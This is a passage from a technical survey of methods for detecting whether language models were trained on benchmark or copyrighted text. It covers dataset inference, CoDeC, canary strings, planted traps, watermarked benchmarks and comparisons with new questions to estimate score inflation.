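Zhao and colleagues propose generating the missing controls. Asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the suspect texts doesn't produce good controls. A small classifier told the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". This is another reason to be wary of quizzes that use model-written paraphrases as wrong options.

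For their post-hoc version of dataset inference, they instead train a generator on some of the suspect texts and have it complete the beginnings of the others. The real endings become the suspect texts, and the generated endings are the controls. Real and generated endings always differ somewhat, so they train two classifiers to distinguish them. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the membership scores. If the second classifier performs significantly better, the model under test was probably trained on the real endings.

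This only works if the generated text is good enough that its wording alone doesn't reveal that it was generated. Otherwise, the membership scores add little information.

### Adding examples to the prompt

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDeC, a method that uses no controls. CoDeC measures the average log-probability of each item twice, once alone and once after another random item from the same benchmark. If the benchmark is unfamiliar, the extra item usually raises the log-probability by showing the model the format and vocabulary. If the model trained on the benchmark, the extra item adds little and may interfere with what the model has memorized. The contamination score is the share of items whose log-probability falls when the extra item is added.

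Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on models with known training data. Its scores for whole datasets separated seen from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999. They treat a score above 80% as a warning sign, and about 100 items are enough for a stable score. But some unseen datasets scored as high as 60%, and they acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove the dataset was in the training data. After they trained a model on part of MMLU, it also scored high on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. CoDeC is therefore sensitive to reworded and closely related training data, which most other tests miss, but it is a poor way to establish which items a model saw.

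| Method | What the tester needs besides token probabilities | What the test measures | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item order | The benchmark file as published | How much more probable the published order is than shuffled ones | The order is arbitrary |
| Dataset inference | Unseen texts from the same source | The difference in average membership score | The two groups differ only in exposure |
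| Post-hoc version | Enough suspect text to train a generator | How much membership scores help separate real from generated endings | The generated text is close to the real text |
| CoDeC | Nothing | The share of items that become less probable after another item | Only training on the benchmark or similar data makes the extra item unhelpful |

Two newer methods work without token probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the model on some of the suspect texts and measures how much its output changes on the rest, since the change is larger for texts from the original training data. This works only if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) needs only generated text, but it excludes cases where the developer trained on fewer than half of the samples, on the grounds that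 dataset inference isn't suited to them. Evaluators can't ignore those cases, because a leak of a third of a benchmark could seriously distort a score.

### How three of the tests did on 25 models

The three methods that Zarzecki and colleagues tried on 25 models were dataset inference, its post-hoc version and CoDeC. The overall total of 201 correct results out of 335 hides large differences between them:

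| Texts and models | Dataset inference | Post-hoc version | CoDeC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four parts of the Pile, Pythia models | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| GSM8K, MMLU and DROP, OLMo 2 models | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Two sets of medical exam questions, medical models | 18 of 28 | Not run | 11 of 28 |
| Training sets for Polish models | 47 of 66 | Not run | 35 of 66 |
| All | 105 of 144 (73%) | 25 of 47 (53%) | 71 of 144 (49%) |

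Dataset inference did well on the Pile, where it had suitable controls. To apply it to ordinary benchmarks, Zarzecki and colleagues compared each benchmark's training split, the items published for training, with its test split. OLMo 2 had trained on the training split of GSM8K but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Dataset inference flagged all three at every model size. Training and test splits can differ in difficulty or style, and the method can't distinguish such differences from exposure, so its correct result for GSM8K is weak evidence that it works. It also missed one of the medical question sets in all seven models that had trained on it.

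The post-hoc version's 13 correct results out of 15 are misleading, because 12 of the cases were clean and it flagged only one of the three contaminated ones. Its generator had too little text to learn from, since Zarzecki and colleagues used 2,000 texts per set to imitate the size of a benchmark. On the Pile, the classifier given only the text reached AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90, so the membership scores could add little. When the generator was trained on nearly all the text in each part of the Pile, those AUCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57 and the number of correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32, but benchmarks rarely contain close to that much text.

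CoDeC flagged every case on the Pile, including all the held-out portions, so it was right in exactly half the cases. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest using it to compare many models on one benchmark and look for outliers. This seems sensible for choosing which models to investigate, but an outlier isn't proof of contamination.

The researchers mostly used default settings, and tuning each method might have improved the results. They also tested for exposure to training splits, which developers are usually free to use. Someone who suspects that a test split leaked can't safely use the training split as a control, because the model may have been trained on that too.

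### How large a leak a test can detect

A pooled test that finds nothing may simply be too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a way to estimate how much of a benchmark must have leaked for a test to notice. It depends on how well the membership score separates seen from unseen items:

e = (average score of seen items − average score of unseen items) / standard deviation of unseen items

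If a share α of the benchmark leaked, the average score of the whole benchmark rises by α × e standard deviations. Averaging over m items shrinks the random variation to 1/√m standard deviations, so the leak stands out by α × e × √m. For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, this must reach about 2.486, which gives

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

With e = 0.5 and 500 items, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a leak only if the leaked fraction is at least 2.486 / (0.5 × 22.4), or about 22% (roughly 111 items).

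| Separation (e) | 30 items | 500 items | 5,000 items |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | Impossible | 44% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 22% | 7% |
| 1 | 45% | 11% | 4% |
| 2 | 23% | 6% | 2% |

The column for 30 items applies to a single year's AIME, so a "clean" result from a test like this is almost no evidence against contamination unless the score separates seen from unseen problems very well.

Realistic values of e may be low. If the scores of seen and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width, Min-K%++'s AUC of 0.559 in the twin experiment corresponds to an e of about 0.21. At that value, the smallest leak detectable with 500 items would be about 53% of the benchmark.

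The table also assumes almost unlimited controls. With m items and n controls, m in the formula becomes 1 / (1/m + 1/n). For 500 items and only 100 controls, the effective m is 83, which raises the smallest detectable share from 22% to 54%. Finding more controls can therefore help more than writing a longer benchmark.

Separation also depends on the form of the leaked items. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model (160 million parameters) on items from SQuAD, another reading-comprehension benchmark, with four copies of each. In units comparable to e, exact copies increased the separation by 1.01, paraphrases by 0.70 and copies with scrambled word order by 0.44. Training on the answers alone made no measurable difference. This suggests that this kind of test could miss a leaked answer key, though larger models might behave differently.

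#### Where the formula fails

Shihab and colleagues also used the formula in reverse, to calculate how many items a test needs to detect a given leak, and found that it fails for small samples. In all nine experiments that passed their checks on the controls, the recommended number of items was too low, typically about 59% of the number needed. The tests had between 1% and 74% power instead of the intended 80%.

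The separation barely changed between the data used for planning and testing, so it doesn't explain the shortfall. The researchers suspect the bell-curve approximation becomes inaccurate when a test uses only a few dozen items, though they didn't isolate the cause. In another experiment, the formula predicted that the test would need 208 to 371 items, and it needed 256 to 512, partly because the researchers only tried sample sizes that doubled each time. The 22% figure is therefore more reliable than one for a very small benchmark, but it is probably still optimistic.

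A better approach is to simulate the test. The tester draws scores at random from known seen and unseen items, runs the exact test on them many times, and increases the sample size until 80% of the runs detect the leak. When Shihab and colleagues did this, the recommended sample sizes gave between 78.5% and 92% power in eight of the nine experiments. In the ninth, the simulation produced no recommendation, while the formula had produced a sample size of 22 items, which gave 1% power.

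Both approaches require some items that the model is known to have seen, and outsiders rarely have these for a commercial model. Outsiders can still report the smallest detectable share for several plausible values of e, so that readers know how much contamination could be present despite a negative result.

Estimating how much of the benchmark leaked is harder still. Shihab and colleagues also devised a lower limit on the leaked share that is guaranteed under few assumptions about the scores, but it never rose above zero in their experiments. They estimate that a tester would need between 3,500 and 79,000 items in each group to certify a leak of 10% to 20%.

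### Choosing which items to flag

An evaluator who has detected a leak may want to remove the leaked items and score the model again. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can pick them out while limiting the expected share of false alarms, known as the false-discovery rate. With 500 items and a 5% limit, it works as follows:

1. The tester calculates a p-value for each item by comparing it with matched controls.
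2. The tester sorts the p-values from lowest to highest.
3. The tester finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × 0.05 / 500.
4. The tester flags the k items with the lowest p-values.

If the 40th p-value is 0.004, it just meets its limit of 40 × 0.05 / 500. If no later p-value meets its own limit, the tester flags 40 items, of which about two might be false alarms. A p-value of 0.004 requires at least 249 controls.

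The procedure is stricter than necessary when many of the items leaked, because it allows for the possibility that none did. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*. Unseen items are equally likely to have any p-value, while leaked items rarely have one near 1, so the researchers use the number of p-values near 1 to estimate how many items are unseen. If they estimate that 40% of the items leaked, they multiply every p-value by 0.6 before applying the procedure. With a 5% limit, 4.94% of the texts they flagged for one Pythia model were false alarms.

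That result comes from WikiMIA, a collection in which old Wikipedia articles count as seen and new ones as unseen. The controls are also new articles, so they match the unseen articles in the test perfectly. In a real investigation, the suspect texts would include old articles that the model wasn't trained on. Maini and colleagues tested this case with Min-K%, one of the scores that Liu and colleagues use. They replaced WikiMIA's old articles with others of similar age that Pythia hadn't been trained on, and the AUC for separating them from the new articles was still about 0.7. A list of flagged texts could therefore contain far more than 5% false alarms, despite the mathematical guarantee.

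Even with excellent controls, the procedure may flag very little. Banaei and colleagues applied it to groups in which half of the documents were members, using the twin as the reference and a 5% limit. The plain reference ratio identified none of the 4,832 members. Dividing it by its standard error identified 54, and screening each kind of document separately raised this to 1,265, with 36 false alarms. When members made up only 5% of the group, the best method identified about five. The same experiment could detect training on a collection with just 13 pairs, so a test can detect a leak without being able to identify most of the leaked items.

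### A plaintiff with many works

Pooling could help a publisher or newspaper that suspects a developer trained on its archive but can't get the model to reproduce any of it. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a scholarly publisher with a large collection of journals. It proposes one test for the collection and another for choosing suspicious documents.

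The collection test checks whether the scores of the publisher's articles follow the same distribution as those of control articles that the model is known not to have seen. Any difference between the two groups, including one in subject or style, can produce a positive result, so the controls must come from comparable journals. Unseen articles from a rival publisher, in the same field and year, would be much better controls than recent articles from the publisher itself.

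A convincing result for a whole archive doesn't show that any particular article was in the training data. Suppose a developer trained on 2,000 of a publisher's 10,000 articles. With e = 0.5 and plenty of controls, the leak would stand out by 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10, four times what the test needs. The p-value would be tiny, but an article chosen at random would have only a 20% chance of having been in the training data.

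This matters in court because copyright covers each work separately, and American statutory damages depend on how many works the defendant infringed. Liu and colleagues cite a film company that accuses Meta of infringing at least 2,396 of its films, with potential damages of more than $350 million. Evidence that Meta used some unknown part of the catalog would not support a claim for every film in it.

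A novelist can pool passages from one book and draw a conclusion about that book, which is the work at issue. But the passages aren't independent, and good controls are scarce, as the blogger experiment showed. For both kinds of plaintiff, a pooled result is probably most useful early in a case, as a reason to demand access to the training data. A search of that data can show which works the developer used.

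## Planting marks before publication

The tests described so far don't require any preparation of the text, but an owner can make detection much easier by adding something before publication that no one else would write. Mapmakers have drawn streets that don't exist, and dictionary editors have made up entries, to detect copying.

### The false listings in *Feist v. Rural*

Rural Telephone Service put a few fictitious listings in its telephone directory to catch copiers. When it refused to license its listings to Feist, a publisher of regional directories, Feist used them anyway. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), 1,309 of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory were identical to Rural's. Most of these were weak evidence of copying by themselves, because two accurate directories of the same towns will share many names and numbers. But Rural had invented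 four of them, and Feist could hardly have found those through its own research.

Feist still won because the Court held 9–0 that the names, towns and telephone numbers were not original to Rural, so copyright didn't protect them, as the Federalist Society recounts. The false listings proved copying but not infringement. A mark planted in a benchmark has a similar limit, since it can show that a model trained on the benchmark but not that this raised the model's score.

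### Canary strings

The best-known mark in AI evaluation is the canary string of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. The string is a long hexadecimal identifier, meant mainly to help developers keep the benchmark out of their training data by finding and deleting every document that contains it. If a model reproduces the string, its developer evidently kept at least one such document.

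The forum post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists five leading models that have recited the canary string: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Google removes documents that contain benchmark questions instead of filtering by canary. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini defended this as the stronger method, because it also catches copies without the string, but would have preferred to use both. Using both makes sense, because a search for known questions misses any benchmark that the developer didn't think to include.

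Reciting BIG-bench's canary string is excellent evidence that a model has seen the string, but much weaker evidence that it has seen the benchmark. People who write about AI evaluation also put the string in their blog posts so that developers will filter the posts out of training data, and the canaries in some other benchmarks are extensions of BIG-bench's. A model could learn the string from any of these pages without seeing any BIG-bench tasks. The tester also has to turn off web search, or a chatbot might look the string up.

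Recalling the benchmark tasks themselves is better evidence of contamination than recalling the canary string. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes a test in which the base GPT-4 model recalled both the string and large portions of code from 4 of 19 benchmark tasks.

Newer benchmarks have started to define what counts as reciting a canary. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, first looks for an exact match, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces, and then for near matches, in case a model gets a character wrong. But the first 22 of the string's 28 characters are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens. A model that guessed these and got the last six wrong would still score at least 0.79 out of 1 for similarity, so the threshold for a near match needs to be well above that.

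The benchmark uses the same string in its public repository and its unpublished test items. If a model reproduces the string, the maintainers have to work out whether the model's developer could have seen the repository. If the unpublished items had a separate string, the maintainers could tell which part had leaked.

### Choosing the mark at random

Models don't recite everything they have seen, but a ranking test can detect much fainter traces of a mark. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, set out a version that works like this:

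1. The owner makes a list of possible marks, such as 1,000 random strings of the same length.
2. The owner draws one at random, inserts it in the text and publishes the text. The other 999 stay secret.
3. After a developer releases a model, the tester computes the probability that the model gives to each of the 1,000 strings.
4. The tester ranks the published string among them.

A model that never trained on the marked text contains no information about which string the owner drew. One of the 1,000 strings has to come first, and the chance that the owner happened to draw that one is 1 in 1,000. First place therefore gives a p-value of 0.001. In general,

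p-value = rank of the published mark / number of possible marks

so 20th place would give 0.02.

The model may assign higher probability to some strings than to others even if it was trained on none of them, but this doesn't bias the result, because the owner was equally likely to draw any of them. A tester who uses matched controls has to argue that they resemble the suspect text. Here the random draw guarantees that the strings are comparable, so the test needs no assumption about the text's style.

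The list of possible marks can also be too long to write out. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article, which gives a billion possibilities. The tester can then compare the published number with a random sample of the others. With a sample of 9,999, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0001.

The guarantee holds only if publishing the mark doesn't change the rest of the training data. A meaningless string hidden in a web page's code should meet this condition, because hardly anyone will read or discuss it. An owner who expects to go to court should deposit the list and the result of the draw with a neutral party before publication. Otherwise the developer could suggest that the owner chose the list after seeing the model's probabilities.

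Some published texts already contain suitable marks. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) tested the open model BLOOM-176B on hashes, random-looking codes computed from data, that appeared in StackExchange posts. The test reliably detected hashes that occurred at least 90 times in the training data. A tester could likewise compare BIG-bench's canary with random strings in the same format. This might reveal that a model was exposed to the canary even if the model doesn't recite it.

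### Can unmarked text prove anything?

Zhang and colleagues also argue that membership inference on ordinary text can't prove that a commercial model trained on it. The false-positive rate is how often the same model, trained without the text, would still give it such a high score. Outsiders can't retrain the model to measure this rate, so they estimate it from other texts, and Zhang and colleagues object to every common way of choosing those texts.

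The usual controls are newer texts and unpublished drafts, which often differ in style from the suspect text. Comparing texts from just before and just after the end of data collection reduces this problem, but it can't test older texts. The developer may also have collected a source months before collection ended, in which case none of the texts from just before the end were in the data.

Even a perfectly matched draft can give a false result, because publication affects what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. Suppose a developer removes every passage of the *Harry Potter* books from its training data. The model will still give the published text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because it has learned about Harry Potter from Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages.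 Someone using the test would wrongly conclude that the model had been trained on the books.

A model may also behave oddly on one text for no discoverable reason. Suppose half of all possible training runs without the text would still give that text a suspiciously high score, while other unseen texts never get one. A tester who measures false positives on the other texts will find a rate of 0%, but the true rate for this text is 50%. The conformal test has the same weakness when the tester doesn't draw the suspect text at random.

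Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof: random canaries, watermarks and the extraction of long passages. For extraction, they give a rough limit:

false-positive rate ≲ prompts tried / plausible continuations

If each token of a 50-token passage had only two plausible values, there would be about 10¹⁵ possible continuations. Even with 250 million prompts, roughly the number that the news publishers' experts sent to OpenAI's models, the chance of producing a given passage by luck would be about 1 in 4.5 million. This calculation assumes that all continuations are equally likely, which is never quite true, and nobody can count them for real text. But it does explain why reproducing a long, distinctive passage is convincing evidence of memorization, while reproducing a short, common phrase like "Find m+n" is not.

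The argument is correct that tests on unmarked text have no guaranteed error rate, but their results can still be strong evidence for or against exposure. The *Harry Potter* objection is more serious for copyright plaintiffs than for evaluators, because an online discussion that restates a benchmark problem with its answer is itself a source of contamination.

### How often a trap must appear

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tested planted passages in a real training run. They worked with the developers of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. Two existing membership tests were barely better than chance at identifying which unmarked books were in the training data, with AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524. The researchers inserted machine-written passages, which they call traps, into 6,000 other books. Each book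 had its own trap, repeated up to 1,000 times.

For comparison, they generated more passages in the same way and left them out of the training data. These are the AUCs for separating the two groups with a reference model:

| Copies in the book | 25-token trap | 50-token trap | 100-token trap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.515 | 0.506 | 0.552 |
| 100 | 0.524 | 0.521 | 0.639 |
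| 1,000 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.748 |

Even the best result is poor evidence about a single book. In a ranking test with 1,000 possible traps and an AUC of 0.748, the published trap would rank about 250th on average, giving a p-value of about 0.25. Traps made of more surprising text worked somewhat better, with an AUC of about 0.8.

Repeating a trap this many times is also impractical in a book. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap add 100,000 tokens, slightly more than the average length of the books in the collection. Websites can hide the traps from readers, and Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a web crawler would still collect the hidden text.

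Larger models probably need fewer copies, which may be one reason 90 were enough for BLOOM-176B. In smaller experiments, Wei and colleagues found that a mark becomes harder to detect as the training data grows, but stays detectable if the model grows too.

Repetition makes traps vulnerable to deduplication, the routine removal of repeated text from training data. Meeus and colleagues argue that most developers remove only duplicate documents, since finding repeated passages takes much more computation. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting slightly different versions of the trap, which a search for exact duplicates would miss.

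### Watermarking a benchmark's wording

The creator of a benchmark can also hide the mark in the wording of its questions by having a language model rewrite them. Before the model picks each token, a program uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes the green tokens more likely. The rewritten questions still read normally, but they contain more green tokens than chance would produce.

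Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, combine this with secret alternatives. They write several versions of each question, each with a different key, and publish only one. The tester checks whether the model gives the published version a higher probability than the average of the secret ones, and a t-test combines the differences across all questions. Using more than five secret versions added little benefit.

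To test the method, they continued training Pythia 1B on 6.7 billion tokens that included one copy of four benchmarks. These are the p-values:

| Benchmark | STAMP | Same test without watermarks | Dataset inference with other unseen questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA | 0.00012 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.00028 | 0.005 | 0.53 |
| MMLU | 0.0007 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| GSM8K | 0.000007 | 0.001 | 0.71 |

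STAMP detected a benchmark from a single copy in the training data, while Oren and colleagues' test of item order missed all three of its single-copy benchmarks. STAMP may be less effective on commercial models, which train on trillions of tokens, because its signal weakened as the researchers added data, though more slowly beyond 4 billion tokens.

The researchers also looked for false alarms. On the original Pythia model, which hadn't seen the watermarked texts, the p-values were between 0.21 and 0.55. They then tested the contaminated model on questions and other texts it hadn't seen, reworded with the same keys as the published ones. The six p-values were between 0.07 and 0.73. This is reassuring, but six tests are far too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of 5% from one of 10%.

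STAMP has a weakness because it drew the public version at random only once for each benchmark. With five secret versions, a pure ranking test could never give a p-value below 1/6. STAMP's much smaller p-values assume that the model has no general preference for the wording that one key produces. Drawing the public version separately for each question would remove the need for this assumption.

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses only one reworded version. The tester feeds the published questions to the model and records which token it considers most probable at each position. For a clean model, about half of these predictions should be green. After a model had trained on 16 copies of the benchmark ARC-Easy, 53% of about 47,000 predictions were green. The excess is small, but the probability of it occurring by chance is about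 10⁻³⁹.

They trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch and compared each p-value with the rise in the model's score:

| Copies | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 5,000 MMLU questions |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 4 | +4.3 points, p = 0.001 | +3.1 points, p = 0.06 | +5.1 points, p = 0.000002 |
| 8 | +9.5 points, p = 0.000003 | +9.9 points, p = 0.00003 | +10.2 points, p < 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | +18.2 points, p < 10⁻¹² | +24.9 points, p < 10⁻¹² | +23.5 points, p < 10⁻¹² |

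The test is useful to an evaluator because it becomes sensitive at about the point where contamination starts to distort the score. Smaller models needed more copies to gain the same 6 points on MMLU, but the p-value was still around 10⁻⁵ when they did. These models were trained on only 10 billion tokens, so it isn't clear that the relationship holds for commercial models.

### Fake questions with random answers

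Watermark tests need token probabilities or at least the model's prediction at every position. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) needs only the model's answers, and is the closest method to Rural's false listings. The benchmark's creator adds fake questions, each containing one of several odd phrases, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!" For each phrase, the creator picks an answer option at random and marks it as correct in every question with that phrase. A model that trained on the file tends to learn which option goes with each phrase.

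With ten options, a clean model's favorite answer to the questions with a given phrase has a 1 in 10 chance of matching the creator's draw. The chance of matching all eight of eight phrases is 0.1⁸, or 1 in 100 million. The chance of matching at least seven is

8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ ≈ 0.00000073

or about 1 in 1.4 million. Because the creator drew the answers at random, this holds even for a model that always picks option A when unsure.

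Of five models fine-tuned on a marked version of the benchmark MMLU-Pro, four matched all eight phrases and the fifth matched seven. None of the clean models matched more than one. When only one phrase was used, two of the five clean models matched it by chance, so a benchmark creator needs several. Fine-tuning on a test file exposes a model to it much more heavily than a stray copy among trillions of training tokens would, so it would be useful to test the method in a full training run.

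### What marks cost and how they fail

Planting marks doesn't help with text that is already published, such as MATH-500 or a novel in bookshops, unless the text happens to contain random strings. Creators can mark new benchmarks and new versions of old ones, but they have to make sure the marks don't spoil the questions.

Wei and colleagues also proposed replacing letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets. Readers can't see the difference, but models process the text as different tokens. When Rastogi and colleagues applied this to TriviaQA, the score of Google's Gemma-2 2B fell from 52.7% to 23.6%. STAMP's rewording changed scores by at most about 3 points and did not change the ranking of five models. That shift is small enough for most purposes, though it could matter when the leading models are nearly tied.

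Rewording can also damage questions. In Sander and colleagues' experiments, a small model spoiled a physics question about the force needed to double an object's acceleration, while a larger model reworded it successfully. Mathematics and code are especially hard to reword because there are few ways to restate a formula. Writers may be less willing than benchmark creators to accept any rewording. When Rastogi and colleagues showed researchers watermarked versions of their own abstracts, the researchers wanted changes to 12 of the 40, and novelists would presumably want many more.

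A developer who wants to hide contamination can remove most marks. Rewording the questions again weakens a watermark, and Sander and colleagues note that training only on the answers would avoid their test. Many accidental leaks also omit the marks. Someone who copies one question into a tutorial will probably leave out the canary and the fake questions, although a watermark in the question's own wording would survive. A benchmark creator should therefore use several kinds of mark and shouldn't treat their absence as evidence that a model is clean.

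## Showing that exposure raised the score

A model that can recite a benchmark question might have answered it correctly without seeing it in training, and training on a reworded version can raise the score without enabling the model to recite the original. An evaluator therefore needs more than a copyright plaintiff's memorization tests to show that exposure raised the score.

The evaluator needs the difference between two scores, one of which nobody can observe:

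score inflation = actual score − score the same model would have had without exposure

A developer could in principle measure a model's score without exposure by retraining it without the benchmark, but this is usually too expensive. Everyone else has to estimate that score from new questions, altered questions or other models. The better a model would have done without exposure, the less exposure can raise its score. A model that would have scored 95% can gain at most 5 points, even with perfect recall of the benchmark.

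### New questions that match the old ones

One approach is to write new questions similar to the benchmark's and check whether the model scores lower on them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, using GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from language models. The researchers' employer, the data company Scale AI, spent about $180,000 on the set.

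Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a given number of steps. Other people then solved the new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed every check. The team kept the 1,205 whose answers best matched GSM8K's in size, since models make more mistakes with large numbers.

When people saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems or 4.07 GSM8K problems. That difference is smaller than its standard error of about 0.39, so GSM1k could still be somewhat easier or harder than GSM8K.

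Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, and the largest drops among all models were about 8 points. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models had also seen GSM8K but could solve such problems anyway. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and that the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

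GSM1k is now mainly of historical interest. It was due for release by June 2025, so newer models may have trained on it. The best models were also already scoring above 95% on GSM8K in 2024.

### A worked comparison

Yi-6B-Chat, a small model from the Chinese company 01.AI, had one of the largest drops. It solved 43.7% of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and 35.7% of the 1,205 new ones, a difference of 8.0 points. If p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of problems, the standard error of the difference is

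SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.437 × 0.563/1,319 + 0.357 × 0.643/1,205) ≈ 1.94 points

The 95% confidence interval is 8.0 ± 1.96 × 1.94, or about 4.2 to 11.8 points.

Chance alone would produce a difference this large in either direction about 4 times in 100,000. Across 50 models, the probability that at least one would show such a difference by chance is still only about 0.2%. But 8.0 is probably an overestimate for this model, because the largest drop among many models tends to be exaggerated by chance.

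The interval also doesn't account for any difference in difficulty between the old and new problems. Suppose a model known to be clean scored 60% on the old problems and 58% on the new ones. Subtracting that 2-point drop lowers the estimate for Yi-6B-Chat by a quarter, to 6 points. If the two comparisons are independent, the interval widens to between 0.6 and 11.4 points, so the evidence for inflation is much weaker.

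Comparing scores on old and new problems is nearly useless for small benchmarks. With 30 problems of each kind, as in two years of the AIME, and scores near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±25 points. With 500 of each, it is about ±6 points.

Even a clear drop doesn't prove that the test questions leaked. A developer might have collected training problems that resemble GSM8K, or chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score. Either would raise the GSM8K score more than the score on the new test, even if the model had never seen the GSM8K test questions.

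### Using other models to correct for difficulty

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, use a whole group of models to estimate the difference in difficulty:

1. The tester runs about 20 reference models, plus one that guesses at random, on the original benchmark and on a similar reference benchmark.
2. The tester sorts the scores on each benchmark and pairs them by rank, so that the fifth-highest score on one goes with the fifth-highest on the other. A smooth curve through these pairs converts a score on the reference benchmark into an expected score on the original.
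3. The tester runs the suspect model on both benchmarks and subtracts its expected score on the original from its actual score.
4. The tester repeats the calculation many times with randomly redrawn models and questions, which gives a p-value and a lower limit for the excess.

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 72% on the original benchmark and 60% on the much easier reference benchmark. Other models that score 60% on the reference benchmark would be expected to score 37% on the original, so the estimated inflation is 35 points, not the 12-point difference between the model's two scores.

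The meaning of the excess depends on the reference benchmark. If the tester uses reworded copies of the original questions, an excess suggests that the model depends on the exact wording. If the tester uses new questions of the same kind, an excess suggests that the model does better on the particular problems in the original benchmark. An excess over a different benchmark for the same skill is harder to interpret, because two mathematics tests, for example, may require different abilities.

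Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on models they had fine-tuned on half of a benchmark. It detected 89% of the models that depended on exact wording and 98% of those whose gains didn't extend to new questions. The best competing method detected 85% and 71%, even with thresholds tuned on questions known to be unseen. Training directly on a benchmark exposes a model to it much more heavily than most accidental leaks do, so detection rates may be lower in ordinary cases.

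They also found large excesses for public models, including Mistral 7B and Yi-34B, whose families' scores had dropped on GSM1k. This is useful confirmation because the two studies used different comparison questions. But Dekoninck and colleagues call any such excess "contamination", even when no benchmark item was in the training data, so their result leaves the cause equally unclear.

Inflated reference models would raise the expected score and hide some or all of the suspect model's excess.

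### Rewording and altering questions

Altering the old questions takes less work than writing new ones. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with the small models they had trained on copies of the MATH test set. The most contaminated models got nearly every original problem right. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores on both versions were 0.04% or less (at most 2 of 5,000 problems), so all of the gain had come from recognizing the original text.

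That result is so clear because the models had almost no mathematical ability. A capable model that has seen a solution may be able to apply it to the same problem with new numbers. Exposure would then raise its score on the altered problem too, as happened with unseen items in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment, and the comparison would underestimate how much exposure raised the original score.

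Altered questions can also be harder than the originals, which would make a clean model's original score look inflated. The tester should therefore run both versions on some models that are unlikely to have seen the benchmark. The tester also needs to check the scoring software. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used evaluation program marked about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions as wrong. If such an error affected one version more than the other, it could create a score difference unrelated to training.

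### Adding test questions to the training data

The most reliable evidence comes from researchers who contaminate a model themselves. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, 2024) mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training data of small models, at random positions. They held out 10,000 questions as a control and removed near-duplicates, so that seeing one question wouldn't help with another. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using a fixed amount of computing efficiently.

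| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

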